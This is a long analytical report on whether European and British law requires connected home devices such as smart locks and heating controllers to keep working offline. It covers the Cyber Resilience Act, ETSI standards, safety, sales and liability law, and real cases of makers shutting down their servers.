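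The argument for reliable servers rests on how the act treats remote data processing. The act defines this as processing at a distance, by software that the maker designed or took responsibility for, without which the product couldn't perform one of its functions. Lawmakers clearly expected some products to depend on servers, and they applied the security rules to those servers rather than banning the dependence. An introductory passage gives the aim as securing the whole product, whether processing happens "locally on the user's device or remotely by the manufacturer". If every basic function had to work locally, the definition would matter only for extra features.

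On this reading, a maker could comply by running servers in two places, filtering hostile traffic and restoring service quickly after a failure. Lawmakers also described the requirements as technology-neutral, so they probably did not mean to prescribe a keypad. A duty to "protect" a function is also weaker than a duty to guarantee it.

Another limit is that the thirteen properties in the list containing 2(h) apply only "where applicable" and on the basis of a risk assessment that the maker writes. The maker can't just ignore 2(h), because it has to record a justification and authorities can ask for the file. But the maker of a decorative lamp could accept that 2(h) applies and still conclude that a good server is enough, because a few hours without the lamp harm nobody. That conclusion is much harder to defend for heating in January or for the lock on the only door to a flat.

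For most products, a reliable server seems to be enough to comply with the law. For locks and heating, the risk assessment may lead manufacturers to provide local operation, since no server can be reliable enough to rule out a long outage and an outage could cause serious harm. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how the law should be read.

### What the Commission's guidance adds

The 84-page guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026) expects the authorities that check products to use it to interpret the act consistently. Cyberresilienceact.eu describes a test for remote processing that splits the act's definition into three questions: whether the processing happens away from the device, whether the product would lose a function without it, and whether the maker is responsible for the software's design.

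SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) explains that the test for remote processing covers any of a product's functions, not only the core one. A lamp with a wall switch can therefore still have remote processing if its app needs the maker's server. The law firm CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* reports that, in the guidance's smart thermostat example, the cloud back-end counts as part of the product. This is good for security, because the maker has to protect its server software as well as the device. But it treats cloud dependence as something to secure, while supporters of an offline duty would want it treated as a fault.

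Under this test, a finished cloud application that a maker rents from another company falls outside the definition, because the maker didn't design it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) likewise separates the software products that the act covers from the mere remote provision of services. If the rented service isn't part of the lock, the lock itself has to protect its basic function when the service fails. The argument for a local fallback could therefore be stronger against this maker than against one that built its own server, a difference that is hard to justify to a user who is locked out.

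### When the maker closes the server itself

Under the act, an incident can be an accident as well as an attack, since makers that report a severe incident must state whether they suspect unlawful or malicious acts. Read literally, the definition could even include the planned closure of a service, because closing a service compromises its availability.

Requirement 2(h) probably doesn't cover a maker's own decision to shut down. The reporting deadlines run from the moment a maker "becomes aware" of an incident, which fits poorly with a decision the maker made itself. A separate provision covers a maker that is going out of business and can no longer comply. It must warn the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, the users, but it doesn't have to leave their products working. If lawmakers had thought that 2(h) already protected people from a maker's closure, they would presumably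 have required more than a warning.

Owners have a better argument against a solvent maker that closes a server halfway through the support period. The maker's server software counts as part of the product, and the maker must correct, withdraw or recall a product that it knows no longer meets the essential requirements. A lock that has lost its server arguably no longer meets the requirement to protect its basic function. This argument is untested, and it wouldn't work after the support period, when the duty to correct ends. If the server closes after that, the owner has only whatever local control the maker built in at the start.

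### Updates and remote commands

The act is more useful against unwanted updates. Makers must give owners an easy way to opt out of any automatic security updates, and must provide security updates separately from feature updates where technically feasible. When Echelon removed offline use from its exercise machines, separate updates might have let owners fix security flaws without losing that feature. But the act gives owners no explicit right to refuse a feature update, and a maker could still require one for its app to work.

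Where applicable, a product must also protect commands and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". A hacked thermostat would fail this requirement. A lock-out like the one in Colorado probably wouldn't, since the customers had joined the programme, though a customer who hadn't understood the terms might dispute having authorised it. The essential requirements don't include a manual shut-off or a rule that a control on the device must override remote commands.

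### "Should" and "shall"

The clearest European text on offline operation is a voluntary standard, EN 303 645, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things*, from the standards body ETSI. It covers connected door locks, smoke detectors, cameras, speakers and appliances, among other products. Provision 5.9-2 of the 2020 edition recommends that devices remain "locally functional" when they lose network access and recover cleanly after a power cut. ETSI published a newer edition, version 3.1.3, in 2024.

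That provision uses the word "should", which marks a recommendation in ETSI's standards. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a product must meet before its maker can claim conformity. A maker can ignore a recommendation and still claim conformity, although EN 303 645 requires it to record its reasons. The maker of an app-only lock, for example, could give as its reason that local operation would need a keypad. Makers don't have to follow the standard at all unless a law or a contract requires it.

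This weakens the standard as a precedent for a legal duty but doesn't rule it out. Engineers and officials agreed years ago that devices should keep working locally, so a legislature wouldn't have to invent the idea. But they chose not to require it for every kind of device, which suggests they expected too many reasonable exceptions.

### The new standards for assistants, locks and toys

ETSI is writing product standards for the Cyber Resilience Act. It released 17 final drafts on August 13, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act*. A list from ETSI (2025) includes EN 304 631 for home voice assistants, EN 304 632 for smart locks and other home security products, and EN 304 633 for certain connected toys.

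ETSI's draft *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026) turns at least part of the old recommendation into a requirement. The "Local operation" clause, in the chapter that implements 2(h), requires the assistant to keep a time-sensitive function working locally when the network fails, if that function doesn't need a network connection to operate. Under the draft, reliable servers are therefore not always enough to satisfy 2(h).

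How much the clause achieves depends on when a function counts as needing the network. Suppose someone tells a speaker to switch off a heater in the same room. Switching off a heater doesn't require the internet, but if the maker has put the speech recognition on its server, this speaker can't obey without a connection. If that counts as needing the network, a maker can avoid the duty by designing the function around a server. The clause would then prohibit only unnecessary failures, such as a speaker that could sound a timer by itself but stops because it has lost contact with the maker. A stricter assessor might ask whether any reasonable design would need the network, which is close to the Open Home Foundation's proposed "feasible locally" test.

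Some of the draft's other availability rules accept that functions will fail:

- The assistant must resume working when power returns, and try to reconnect cleanly after losing the network.
- If it provides time-sensitive functions of at least medium importance, it must warn the user before or when one becomes unavailable because of a lost connection or a failing power supply.
- If those functions need the network, it must give them priority when network capacity runs short, or let the user choose.

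For the riskiest functions, the draft standard also requires the device to check its core software at startup. A note allows the maker to let an authorised user change the keys or other material used for that check. Makers therefore can't cite the standard as a reason to deny owners any right to unlock their devices and install their own software, though it doesn't oblige them to allow this.

The clause on local operation does not apply to locks or toys, which have their own draft standards. The lock standard is important because a mandatory requirement for local operation in its final version would help people who use smart locks more than anything in EN 303 645. The toy standard is less relevant here, since a toy that stops working rarely endangers anyone. DIN's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home products with security functionalities* (2026) shows that on August 19 Germany's standards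 body began a project to adopt the lock standard.

The drafts could still change. In August, cyberresilienceact.eu reported that the public enquiry would end between mid-September and mid-November, depending on the product, and that the Commission had not yet cited any standard for the act. Even a cited standard is optional, but a lock maker that didn't follow it would normally have to pay an outside assessor and defend its own solution, so most would probably follow it.

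### The radio rules and the British regime

EN 18031 is already in use, but it does little to ensure that devices work offline. This three-part standard supports cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, including Wi-Fi products, that have applied in the EU since August 2025. Those rules require equipment to avoid harming networks, to protect personal data and, if it handles money, to guard against fraud. A lock that stayed shut during a server outage could satisfy all of them. The standard's resilience requirement concerns denial-of-service attacks on the equipment, and a device can withstand such an attack but still be useless without its maker's servers. The Eclipse Foundation reports that the Commission has drafted a repeal of the radio rules, effective December 11, 2027, the day the Cyber Resilience Act takes over.

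Britain's regime is narrower still. The British government's 2018 code of practice for connected consumer products had thirteen guidelines, including one on making systems resilient to outages, and ETSI based EN 303 645 on that code. But the government made only three subjects compulsory under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. Since April 29, 2024, makers have had to avoid universal default passwords, tell people how to report security problems, and publish a minimum period for security updates. The law doesn't say how long that period must be, and it doesn't require resilience to outages.

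### One lock under each text

The app-only lock from the earlier comparison has no keypad or keyhole, and its app must log in through the maker's server. In this example, the maker sells it in the EU and Britain in March 2028. A year later, attackers take the server down for three days, and the owner can't get in.

| Text | Force for this lock | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, point 2(h) | Binding in the EU | Arguable breach; the maker would point to its server protections |
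| EN 303 645 | Voluntary, and only a recommendation | Falls short, but can still conform if the maker records its reasons |
| ETSI's local-operation clause, if the lock standard had the same wording | Voluntary route to compliance | Depends on whether opening the door "needs" a network |
| EN 18031 | Supports radio rules due to end in December 2027 | No breach from the lock-out alone |
| British product security regime | Binding in Britain | No breach from the lock-out alone |

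Under 2(h), the owner has the better argument. Opening the door is a basic function, an attack on a server is a foreseeable incident, and keypads and keyholes are well-established technology. The maker's best reply is that every extra way to open the lock gives a burglar another way in, and the act does require products to limit their exposure to attack. That might justify leaving out a particular keypad, but it doesn't really justify leaving out every local way to open the lock.

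If the maker had simply closed the server in 2030, the owner would have to rely on the untested argument about keeping a product in conformity. If it had closed the server after support ended, the act would probably not help the owner. The act is weakest in these two cases, which are the ones that most worry supporters of an offline duty.

A single EU country can't easily fill the gap with its own law. On matters the act covers, member states may not make compliant products meet extra cybersecurity requirements before they go on sale. A national law that required a keyhole to protect against cyberattacks would probably conflict with this rule. A law that required one for fire safety might survive because it would address a different risk, though lock makers would probably challenge it. From December 2027, consumer groups will also be able to bring collective actions over breaches of the act.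 A case about an app-only lock could be the first in which courts decide what 2(h) requires, perhaps before the Commission's first review of the act, due by December 11, 2030.

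## What European product, sales and liability law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act gives owners little help when a maker deliberately shuts down a server, and it won't cover most devices sold before December 2027. Other EU laws may help owners more. Safety rules affect whether someone can stop a device, and an energy regulation affects whether they can disconnect it. Sales law covers how long a device must keep working, and liability law covers who pays if it causes harm.

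### Stopping the device

The main safety standard for household appliances is IEC 60335-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Europe has its own edition, EN IEC 60335-1. In an amendment, IEC (2006) defined "remote operation" as control by a command that someone can give out of sight of the appliance, for example by telecommunications or sound. This covers phone apps and voice assistants, but not an infra-red remote on its own, presumably because its user is normally in the same room.

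Manufacturers generally read the standard as requiring three things of an appliance that accepts remote commands. It needs an easily visible switch that stops it. Its own controls, if it has any, must take priority over remote ones. And someone must set it to remote mode by hand, at the appliance, before remote commands will work. Manufacturers can leave out the switch and the manual setting step if the appliance can run unattended without creating a hazard.

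The priority rule is close to what the locked-out customers in Colorado lacked. If a room heater had a knob, the knob would have to override the app. But a wall thermostat usually counts as a control rather than an appliance, and comes under a separate family of standards, IEC 60730. The words "if it has any" also mean that a heater doesn't need a knob.

The standard comes close to guaranteeing a manual shut-off for appliances that could start a fire, but it falls short if the stop switch itself works through software. The part on cookers and hobs, IEC (2024), has a binding annex on evaluating software, but its annex on operating induction hobs remotely is only guidance. A European amendment on appliances that contain radios, iTeh Standards' *EN IEC 60335-1:2023/A11:2023* (2023), requires testers to keep transmitters running continuously during the heating tests. This could catch a radio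 that makes an appliance overheat, but it doesn't affect who can switch the appliance off.

A standard like this isn't law by itself. The Low Voltage Directive of 2014 requires electrical equipment to be safe, in general terms that don't mention apps or dials. If the Commission has cited a standard, makers who follow it are presumed to comply with the directive, as under the Cyber Resilience Act. They may choose another design, but they would then have to prove that it was safe, and few makers of cheap heaters would want to do that.

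Equipment with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth comes under the Radio Equipment Directive instead. That directive has the same safety objectives but no voltage limits, so even a battery-powered lock has to meet those objectives.

Regulation 2023/988 on general product safety, which has applied since December 13, 2024, covers risks that more specific laws leave out. Makers may sell only safe products. Where the nature of the product calls for it, they must consider whether outside interference could make it unsafe, including through a possible loss of its connection. A heater that stuck at full power when its server shut down could fail this test. One that stopped heating would be harder to call dangerous, except perhaps in a home with a baby or a frail person. After a recall, the maker generally has to offer at least two of repair, replacement and refund. The regulation therefore aims to keep products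 safe, but it leaves the choice of controls to the maker and doesn't guarantee any of the four capabilities.

### Disconnecting it

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/826* (2023) limits how much power household and office equipment uses on standby. Since May 9, 2025, it has also required any covered product that can join a wireless network to let the user turn off its wireless connections, and required the maker to explain how.

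The main exception is for equipment that needs a single wireless connection for its intended use and has no wired one. A coffee machine with Wi-Fi can make coffee without it, so its owner must be able to turn the Wi-Fi off. A Wi-Fi-only camera that sends everything to the maker's server needs the connection, so its maker doesn't have to let the owner turn it off. The right to turn off wireless connections is therefore weakest for the products that depend most on the cloud, whose owners have the most reason to want it.

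The energy regulation also lets a maker leave the option out if it gives a technical justification. In that case, where applicable, the packaging must state at the point of sale that the user can't deactivate the wireless connections.

The covered products include ovens, hobs, speakers, video cameras, games consoles, and motor-operated blinds, doors and gates. The version of the list adopted in 2023 doesn't name thermostats or heating controls. Washing machines and dishwashers have their own regulations. The rules also apply only to equipment that needs mains power to work as intended, which excludes battery-powered smart locks. So locks and heating controls, the two products that matter most in an outage, mostly fall outside the right to disconnect.

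Even a covered product doesn't have to do anything useful once its owner has disconnected it. The regulation defines a "main function" as one that delivers the main service for which the equipment is designed, tested and marketed. That is close to a basic function, and a legislature could borrow the wording, but the definition only helps to decide when a product should switch to a low-power mode. The European Commission's *Do products in the scope of Regulation (EU) 2023/826* considers whether a standby mode is required for a speaker that can play music through a cable but otherwise needs an app to control it. It doesn't address how much the speaker should do without the app.

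The standby regulation doesn't require a physical off switch, so a product can comply without one. In off mode, a product is still plugged in but provides no function, and the regulation caps its power use at half a watt, falling to 0.3 watts in May 2027. A maker can offer standby instead of off mode, and a signal from outside can wake a product in networked standby.

The regulation is stricter about updates. An update can't worsen the product's energy use or the maker's other declared figures unless the user explicitly agrees beforehand. If the user rejects the update, the product's performance must stay the same. Sports equipment is on the list, so this would cover a mains-powered exercise machine like the ones that lost offline use through an Echelon update. The rule probably wouldn't have stopped that update, because offline use isn't one of the declared figures. But it lets owners refuse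 an update without losing performance, and a similar rule could protect a product's basic function.

### Keeping it working

Under the EU's Sale of Goods Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/771*), a shop that sells a connected product is partly responsible for the server behind it. The directive covers "goods with digital elements", which can't perform their functions without some digital content or service. If the sale includes access to a server, the seller is responsible for the server even when another company runs it. If it is unclear whether the sale included the service, the law presumes that it did.

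The product must match the contract and also meet an objective test. It must be fit for the purposes for which people normally use such goods, and its durability, functionality and security must be normal for goods of that type and what a buyer can reasonably expect, taking the maker's advertising into account. The Repair Directive has added repairability to this list. None of this requires a manual control, but if a maker advertises a lock as opening "even without the internet", the shop that sells it is generally liable if it doesn't.

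The seller must also make sure that the buyer receives the updates needed to keep the product in this condition. While governments were negotiating the text, the Council of the EU (2018) described this duty as one of the major innovations over the previous directive, from 1999. How long it lasts depends on what the contract provides:

- **A one-off supply**, such as a thermostat sold with its firmware and no continuing service. The seller answers for faults that were present at delivery and appear within two years. Updates must continue for as long as a buyer can reasonably expect, which may be longer than two years.
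- **A continuous supply**, such as a thermostat sold with access to a server. The seller answers for the service, and must ensure updates, for two years. If the contract promises a longer service, the seller's responsibility lasts as long as the promise.

Under these rules, a buyer of a cloud-dependent thermostat has firm rights for two years, during which the seller must prove that the service was working properly. But if the contract promises no longer period, the duty to update may end sooner than it would for a thermostat that never used a server, and the maker has little reason to promise a longer one.

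Sellers can also avoid the objective test by specifically telling the buyer that a product falls short of what is normal and getting the buyer to accept this expressly and separately. The buyer can't then complain about it later. A sentence in the general terms isn't enough, but a separate box that said "this lock will stop opening when our server closes" probably would be, at least for that defect. Many buyers might decide against the product after reading it, so the notice could have some of the effect that American supporters of disclosure want from a label.

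When a product doesn't conform to the contract, the buyer can first choose between free repair and free replacement, unless one of them is impossible or disproportionately expensive. If the seller refuses or fails to provide the remedy, the buyer can ask for part of the price back or, unless the problem is minor, end the contract. A shop usually can't repair a thermostat that stopped working because another company shut down its server, so the buyer's practical options are a different model or a full or partial refund.

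The directive entitles buyers to a working product for a limited time, and the seller can use either a server or local control to provide it. During that time, buyers have some protection against a shutdown, but the directive doesn't guarantee any of the four capabilities. Countries can't simply add stricter conformity rules, because the directive sets the level of protection for the whole EU, but they may give buyers longer to claim. Ireland allows up to six years, and Dutch law ties the claim to how long such a product should last.

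### Design rules and early obsolescence

The EU also has newer laws meant to make products last longer. According to the recitals of the Repair Directive, as reproduced by Lexaris, Regulation 2024/1781 covers how makers design products, Directive 2024/825 covers what buyers learn before a purchase, and the Repair Directive covers repair after the sale.

Of these laws, Regulation 2024/1781, the Ecodesign Regulation, could do the most for offline operation. It sets no detailed rules for thermostats, but it allows the Commission to adopt binding requirements for groups of products on matters such as durability, reliability and repairability. It also treats missing software updates as one cause of premature obsolescence. A future rule could therefore require heating controls to keep working without a server, on the grounds that a working controller shouldn't become waste. The Commission could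 adopt this rule without a new act of parliament, but it would first have to study the product group and show that the rule doesn't cost too much. Until then, owners gain nothing from the regulation's general aims.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) regulates advertising and the information traders give buyers. The practices it targets include greenwashing and the premature failure of goods, according to *Directive (EU) 2024/825* from Ireland's Department of Enterprise. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Consumer rights* explains that the directive clarifies traders' liability for what they tell buyers, or fail to tell them, about early obsolescence and unnecessary software updates. For example, a trader can't present an update as necessary if it only adds features, or hide that an update will make a device work less well.

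Since September 27, 2026, the same directive has required online and physical shops to tell buyers about guarantees, their rights when goods don't conform, software updates and repair options, according to CCIFP's *Guarantees, repairs, software updates*. These duties help buyers compare products, as the American disclosure bills would, but a seller who complies can still offer a lock that stops working when its server shuts down.

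One of the bans goes further and forbids a trader to advertise a product containing a feature introduced to limit its durability, if the trader has information about that feature. Dependence on a server that the maker already plans to close after three years might count as such a feature. The maker would reply that it introduced the server to provide remote access and that the product's short life was only a consequence. For most products this would be true, so the ban would probably apply only to a maker whose internal documents showed that it wanted the device to fail.

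### Data without control

The Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, has applied since September 12, 2025. It gives users access to the data that their connected products generate and lets them have it sent to another company, but it does not give them a right to take over the device. Makers must also design newer products so that users can access the data easily, and directly from the product where relevant and technically feasible.

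The owner of a thermostat can use these rights to obtain the temperature history and pass it to an energy adviser. The act doesn't give the owner a right to send the thermostat a new temperature by a route the maker hasn't provided. In the AWS system, for instance, the act covers reading the state that the thermostat last reported, but not changing the state that an app requests, which is how the app controls the thermostat. Direct access to the data could still help someone build a replacement service, since a program needs to know the room's temperature to regulate it. But to control the thermostat over the home network, the program would also need a way to send it commands, and if the data is available only through the maker's server, access ends when that server shuts down.

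### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Campaigners who want games to stay playable had placed some hope in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which was published as a proposal on November 11, 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member country. The existing list of banned practices would carry over, presumably including the recent additions on software updates. New rules would cover manipulative interfaces, influencer marketing, personalised advertising and prices, addictive design, and fairness in contracts.

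The rule on manipulative interfaces could reach home devices through their apps. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the rule would cover every trader with an online interface, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements. A thermostat app that tricked its owner into accepting a subscription or an update that removed a feature might well break the rule. An honest notice that the server will close within days probably wouldn't, because it wouldn't deceive anyone.

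*Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the proposal would give users the right to switch off features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. Katarina Barley, a member of the European Parliament, objects that companies should have to leave such features off until the user turns them on. The Commission answered critics like her that many adults like the features and should have the choice. The Open Home Foundation demands that cloud features, too, be off until the user turns them on.

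The Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act, and its rules would apply only a year after it enters into force. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) find many valuable ideas in the text but have questions about its scope and coherence. Supporters of an offline duty have time to propose an amendment, but they would have to explain why a rule about hardware belongs in a law about commercial practices. The Ecodesign Regulation looks like a better fit for such a rule.

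### Paying for harm

People injured by a faulty product in the EU can usually claim against its maker without proving that the maker was careless. The current rules date from 1985. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces them for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

Software now counts as a product in its own right. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* says the rules also cover interconnected digital services that affect a product's safety. A server that regulates a home's heating is one example. A thermostat maker can't avoid liability by saying the device was sound when it left the factory if the danger came from software, an update, a missing update or a connected service under the maker's control.

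The directive comes closest to an offline duty in a non-binding introductory passage. The passage says that makers aren't responsible for the customer's internet connection, but that a product which relies on internet access could be defective if it fails to stay safe when the connection is lost. That could cover an oven that kept heating because the "stop" command never arrived, or a lock that trapped someone during a fire.

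The directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes the defective product itself and property used only for work. A family that couldn't use its smart lights for a month would have no claim. The directive therefore doesn't directly guarantee any capability, such as offline operation or a manual off switch. It gives makers of heaters, cookers and locks a financial reason to provide manual controls and a safe state, but gives makers of decorative lamps almost none.

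### A heating controller in its fourth year

Suppose a household buys a heating controller for €240 in January 2027, shortly after the maker placed it on the market. The controller has no dial, and its app works only through the maker's server. The maker gave no end date for the service. In November 2030, after two months' notice, the maker closes the server while the family is away. They had turned the heating off through the app during a mild week, and when a frost follows, they can't turn it back on. A pipe bursts and causes €6,000 of damage to the floor.

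The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't help, since the controller was on the market before December 2027. The standby regulation doesn't either, because its list leaves out heating controls. The family has two possible claims:

| Loss | Defendant | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The controller, in a country with a two-year limit | The shop | Probably nothing, unless the shop still owed updates |
| The controller, in a country with a six-year limit | The shop | A replacement or a refund, if the fault existed at delivery |
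| The floor | The maker, or the importer if the maker is outside the EU | Compensation, perhaps reduced |

The claim for the controller depends on when the shop's responsibility ended. Access to a server looks like a continuous supply, and the contract set no length for it, so the two-year limit had passed by January 2029. In a country with that limit, the family's best argument is that the controller's built-in software was a separate, one-off supply. On that view, the shop should have ensured an update that kept the controller usable, because buyers expect heating equipment to last much longer than four years. The update could have let the app work over the home network, for example. Bose managed this for its speakers. The shop would answer that the software still works as it did when sold, and that only the service has ended. The shop's argument seems slightly stronger, though a court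 that cared about the directive's aim of durability could side with the family.

Under a six-year limit, the family can argue that a controller with no local control was never durable enough, and that this defect became apparent only when the server closed. The shop can't repair the server. If it replaces the controller, it must also pay for removing the old one and installing the new one, and it can't charge the family for their normal use of the old one. A refund may be worth less, because national law settles the details. If a court deducted nearly four years of use from an expected life of twelve, the family would get back about €160.

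The result would be different if the controller had a dial and had lost only its app. A neighbour could then have turned the heating on, and the family could ask for a price reduction in proportion to the lost value. If such a controller is worth €240 with remote control and €90 without it, the reduction is €150, before any allowance for the years of use.

A sentence on the box could have promised the app service until 2033. If that promise had been part of the contract, the shop would have been responsible for the service until then, in every EU country. A published support date is therefore more valuable to a European buyer than you would expect from the American bills, provided that the date covers the server and is part of the sale.

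The shop may have to pay for a decision it had no part in. The directive lets it seek the money from the responsible company further up the supply chain, but *Goods with Digital Elements And The Seller's Updating Obligation* concludes that the rules for doing so are much less detailed than those protecting the buyer. If the maker is bankrupt, the shop probably bears the loss. If the shop has closed too, the family's sales claim is close to worthless, unless the maker or someone else gave a separate guarantee.

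The claim for the floor is against the maker and doesn't depend on the two-year limit. The family would have to show that the controller was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The server was a service under the maker's control, and people can reasonably expect a heating controller to protect a home from frost, or at least to have some way of turning the heating on. The maker's best defence is that it gave the family two months' notice that the app would stop, and they left for a trip in November without replacing the controller. A court might reduce the award for that reason, or find that the warning made the product safe enough. The warning is a weaker defence if the controller couldn't turn the heating on without the app.

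If the maker is based outside the EU, the family can claim against the importer, and in some cases against the maker's agent in the EU or a warehouse company that handled the delivery. This helps people who buy cheap devices from foreign brands, which may be hard to sue anywhere. The family is in a harder position if a European maker goes bankrupt, because there may be no importer to claim against and they may depend on the maker's insurance.

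## Devices that stopped working when the maker withdrew

Since at least 2016, makers have left customers with devices that did less than before or stopped working, although the burst pipe and the €240 heating controller are invented examples. Some makers closed a server because they no longer wanted to run it, and others ran out of money. In a few cases, software disabled a device while its maker was still in business. These causes need different legal remedies.

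### Servers closed by choice

From September 2013, Revolv sold a $299 hub whose radios let one app control lights, locks, sound systems and thermostats from many brands. It came with a "lifetime subscription", according to perzanow.ski's *FTC's Revolv investigation*. The thermostat maker Nest bought Revolv in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub. In late February 2016, Nest announced in the app and on Revolv's website that the hub would stop working on May 15. It eventually ended the service on June 19.

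The Revolv app communicated with the hub over the home's Wi-Fi as well as through a cloud service, but the hub still became useless when the service closed. Presumably some step in each command depended on the server. A local connection is therefore not enough to let an owner control a device over the home network.

Nest first offered to deal with complaints case by case, but within a couple of weeks it was offering full refunds. In its closing letter of July 7, the FTC (2016) said it had considered the refunds, Nest's efforts to tell buyers about them, and the small number of hubs sold, which it didn't publish. Staff added that closing the case did not mean that no violation had occurred. They cited a 1986 decision in which the FTC held that Orkin, a pest-control company, had acted unfairly by promising customers a "lifetime" guarantee for a fixed annual fee and then raising the fee.

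Soon afterwards, in *What happens when the sun sets on a smart product?*, the agency's Jessica Rich saw "serious issues at play" when a company's own decision unexpectedly stops a product from working. But the Revolv case gives owners little to rely on. It suggests that a company that refunds everyone can avoid enforcement, but it doesn't show what would happen to one that refunds nobody. Full refunds are also much easier when few people bought the product.

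Owners of Nest's own early thermostats lost much less. On October 25, 2025, Google removed the first two generations, which date from 2011 to 2014, from its apps. Fight to Repair explains that owners could no longer check or change the temperature by phone, receive notifications or use voice assistants. They also lost Home/Away Assist, which adjusts the heating according to whether anyone is in. According to a notice quoted in the forum thread *Futurehome smart hub owners must pay new $117 subscription or lose access*, the temperature, mode, schedules and settings would still be available on the thermostat itself. Existing schedules should also keep running, the notice said, so a household that never used the app might not have noticed any change.

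Belkin's closure of its Wemo service comes close to a controlled test of home-network control, because the same plug could keep or lose phone control depending on how its owner had set it up. Belkin announced the closure in 2025 and shut down the app and cloud features for its Wemo switches and plugs on January 31, 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Belkin reminds users that its Wemo smart home products are shutting down* (2026). Remote access and voice control stopped. But 9to5Mac quotes Belkin's assurance that products configured for HomeKit, Apple's smart-home system, would keep working through it without the Wemo app or cloud. So would a few newer products that use Thread.

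Particle.news' *Belkin to End Wemo Cloud Services and App Support in January 2026* says the closure affected products sold between August 2015 and November 2023. Someone who bought a plug at the end of that period got just over two years of service. Belkin offered partial refunds only for products still under warranty, which probably excluded most owners.

Neato had already gone out of business, but its parent company, Vorwerk, had promised that the app for its robot vacuums would work until 2028. 9to5Mac's *Neato cloud shutdown is the latest example of a failed company* reports that Vorwerk then decided to close the servers before the end of 2025. Owners had only weeks to prepare. Home Assistant's *Neato cloud is about to be disabled* (2025) warned people in October that they would also lose control of their vacuums through its independent software, because its Neato connection needed the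 same servers.

A published end date for support protects owners only if someone can enforce it. The American model disclosure act would forbid makers from shortening the support period. That would help owners against a solvent parent company, like Neato's parent Vorwerk, if the law treated the parent as the maker. California's amended bill would have excused some insolvent makers, and Vorwerk might have argued that Neato was one of them.

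### Makers that ran out of money

Insteon shut down without warning in April 2022, and its customers' cloud-dependent smart-home systems stopped working. Three days later, its status page still read "All Services Online", according to Slashdot's *Insteon Looks Dead, Just Like Its Users' Smart Homes*. A group of customers bought the business and restarted the service by June. CNX Software's *Is your smart home product being shutdown* (2022) reports that people with an Insteon hub then had to pay $39.95 a year. The fee seems easier to defend than most, because the alternative was no service and some of the customers had put up the money to restore it.

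Gigaset, a German telephone maker, closed the servers for its smart-home and care products on March 29, 2024. VTech (2024) had announced in January that it would buy Gigaset's assets, but the sale did not include the smart-home business. aesag.ch's *Gigaset Smart Home/Care will discontinue its services on March 29, 2024* explains that Gigaset, which was going through insolvency proceedings, had looked for another buyer for these products and found none.

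*A Giga-Sunset For Gigaset IoT Devices* (Voronova, 2024) reports that Gigaset's connected devices had no local mode and stopped working when the company's servers closed. Third-party programs for controlling them also stopped working because they relied on Gigaset's cloud. Technical documentation that might have helped someone build a replacement had disappeared from the web. Second-hand devices were still on sale on eBay, to buyers who may not have known about the closure.

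The new owner of Gigaset's telephone business had never agreed to run the smart-home servers, so the survival of that business doesn't show that shutting them down was a company's choice, as some people call it. A local mode built in before the sale would still have protected the customers.

When VanMoof went bankrupt in 2023, riders needed a competitor's app to save the digital keys to their bicycles in case VanMoof's servers shut down. VanMoof could have prevented this risk by giving each rider a copy of the key with the bicycle. Home locks that need a server to issue a key have the same weakness and could have the same cheap solution.

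### The Futurehome subscription

Futurehome's servers kept running, but customers had to start paying for them. The Norwegian company went bankrupt in May 2025. According to Futurehome's *Terms of Use* (2025), FHSD Connect bought the rights to the platform from the bankruptcy estate on May 20. Rojas (2026), in *A smart home hub sold once for a flat fee*, reports that former owners of Futurehome were behind half of the purchase, and that the original company had promised customers no subscription fees after they bought the hub.

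The new subscription began on June 26, with a four-week free trial. Techdirt's *Smart Home Device Maker Renders Devices Dumb* gives the initial price as 1,188 kroner a year, about $117. Futurehome's *FAQ Subscription* now lists 1,380 kroner, an increase of 16%. The company says its energy controls save active users 280 to 350 kroner a month, well above the monthly cost of 115. That may be a good reason for a new customer to subscribe, but existing customers had already paid for a hub on the understanding that it would need no subscription.

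Estimates of the number of affected households range from "over 30,000", advertised on Futurehome's website, to 38,000, a company claim repeated by Techdirt. Both figures apparently come from the company, and neither distinguishes households that owned a hub outright from those that got one through a housing cooperative. If every household paid the fee at its original price, it would bring in about 36 million kroner a year from 30,000 households, or 45 million from 38,000.

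There is also disagreement about what happened to people who didn't pay. Fight to Repair reported that a firmware update disabled local network functions and made the devices virtually useless. Futurehome's own list is less severe:

- Thermostats and dimmers still work by hand at the wall, without schedules or app control.
- Wired lights work from the wall switch. Wireless switches work if they are linked directly to a light, and stop working if their signal goes through the hub.
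- The car charger starts as soon as someone plugs in the cable, whatever electricity costs at that hour.
- Linked smoke detectors still set each other off if the direct links between them are in place.
- Sensors stop sending data to the app, and owners no longer get alerts on their phones.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the hub lost almost everything people had bought it for while the devices around it kept their basic functions. But Futurehome also says outside software can still reach the hub through its local interface, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the update disabled local functions. The company warns that this interface may change, and its terms allow it to alter the hub's firmware without further notice, so an owner who relies on the interface could suddenly lose it.

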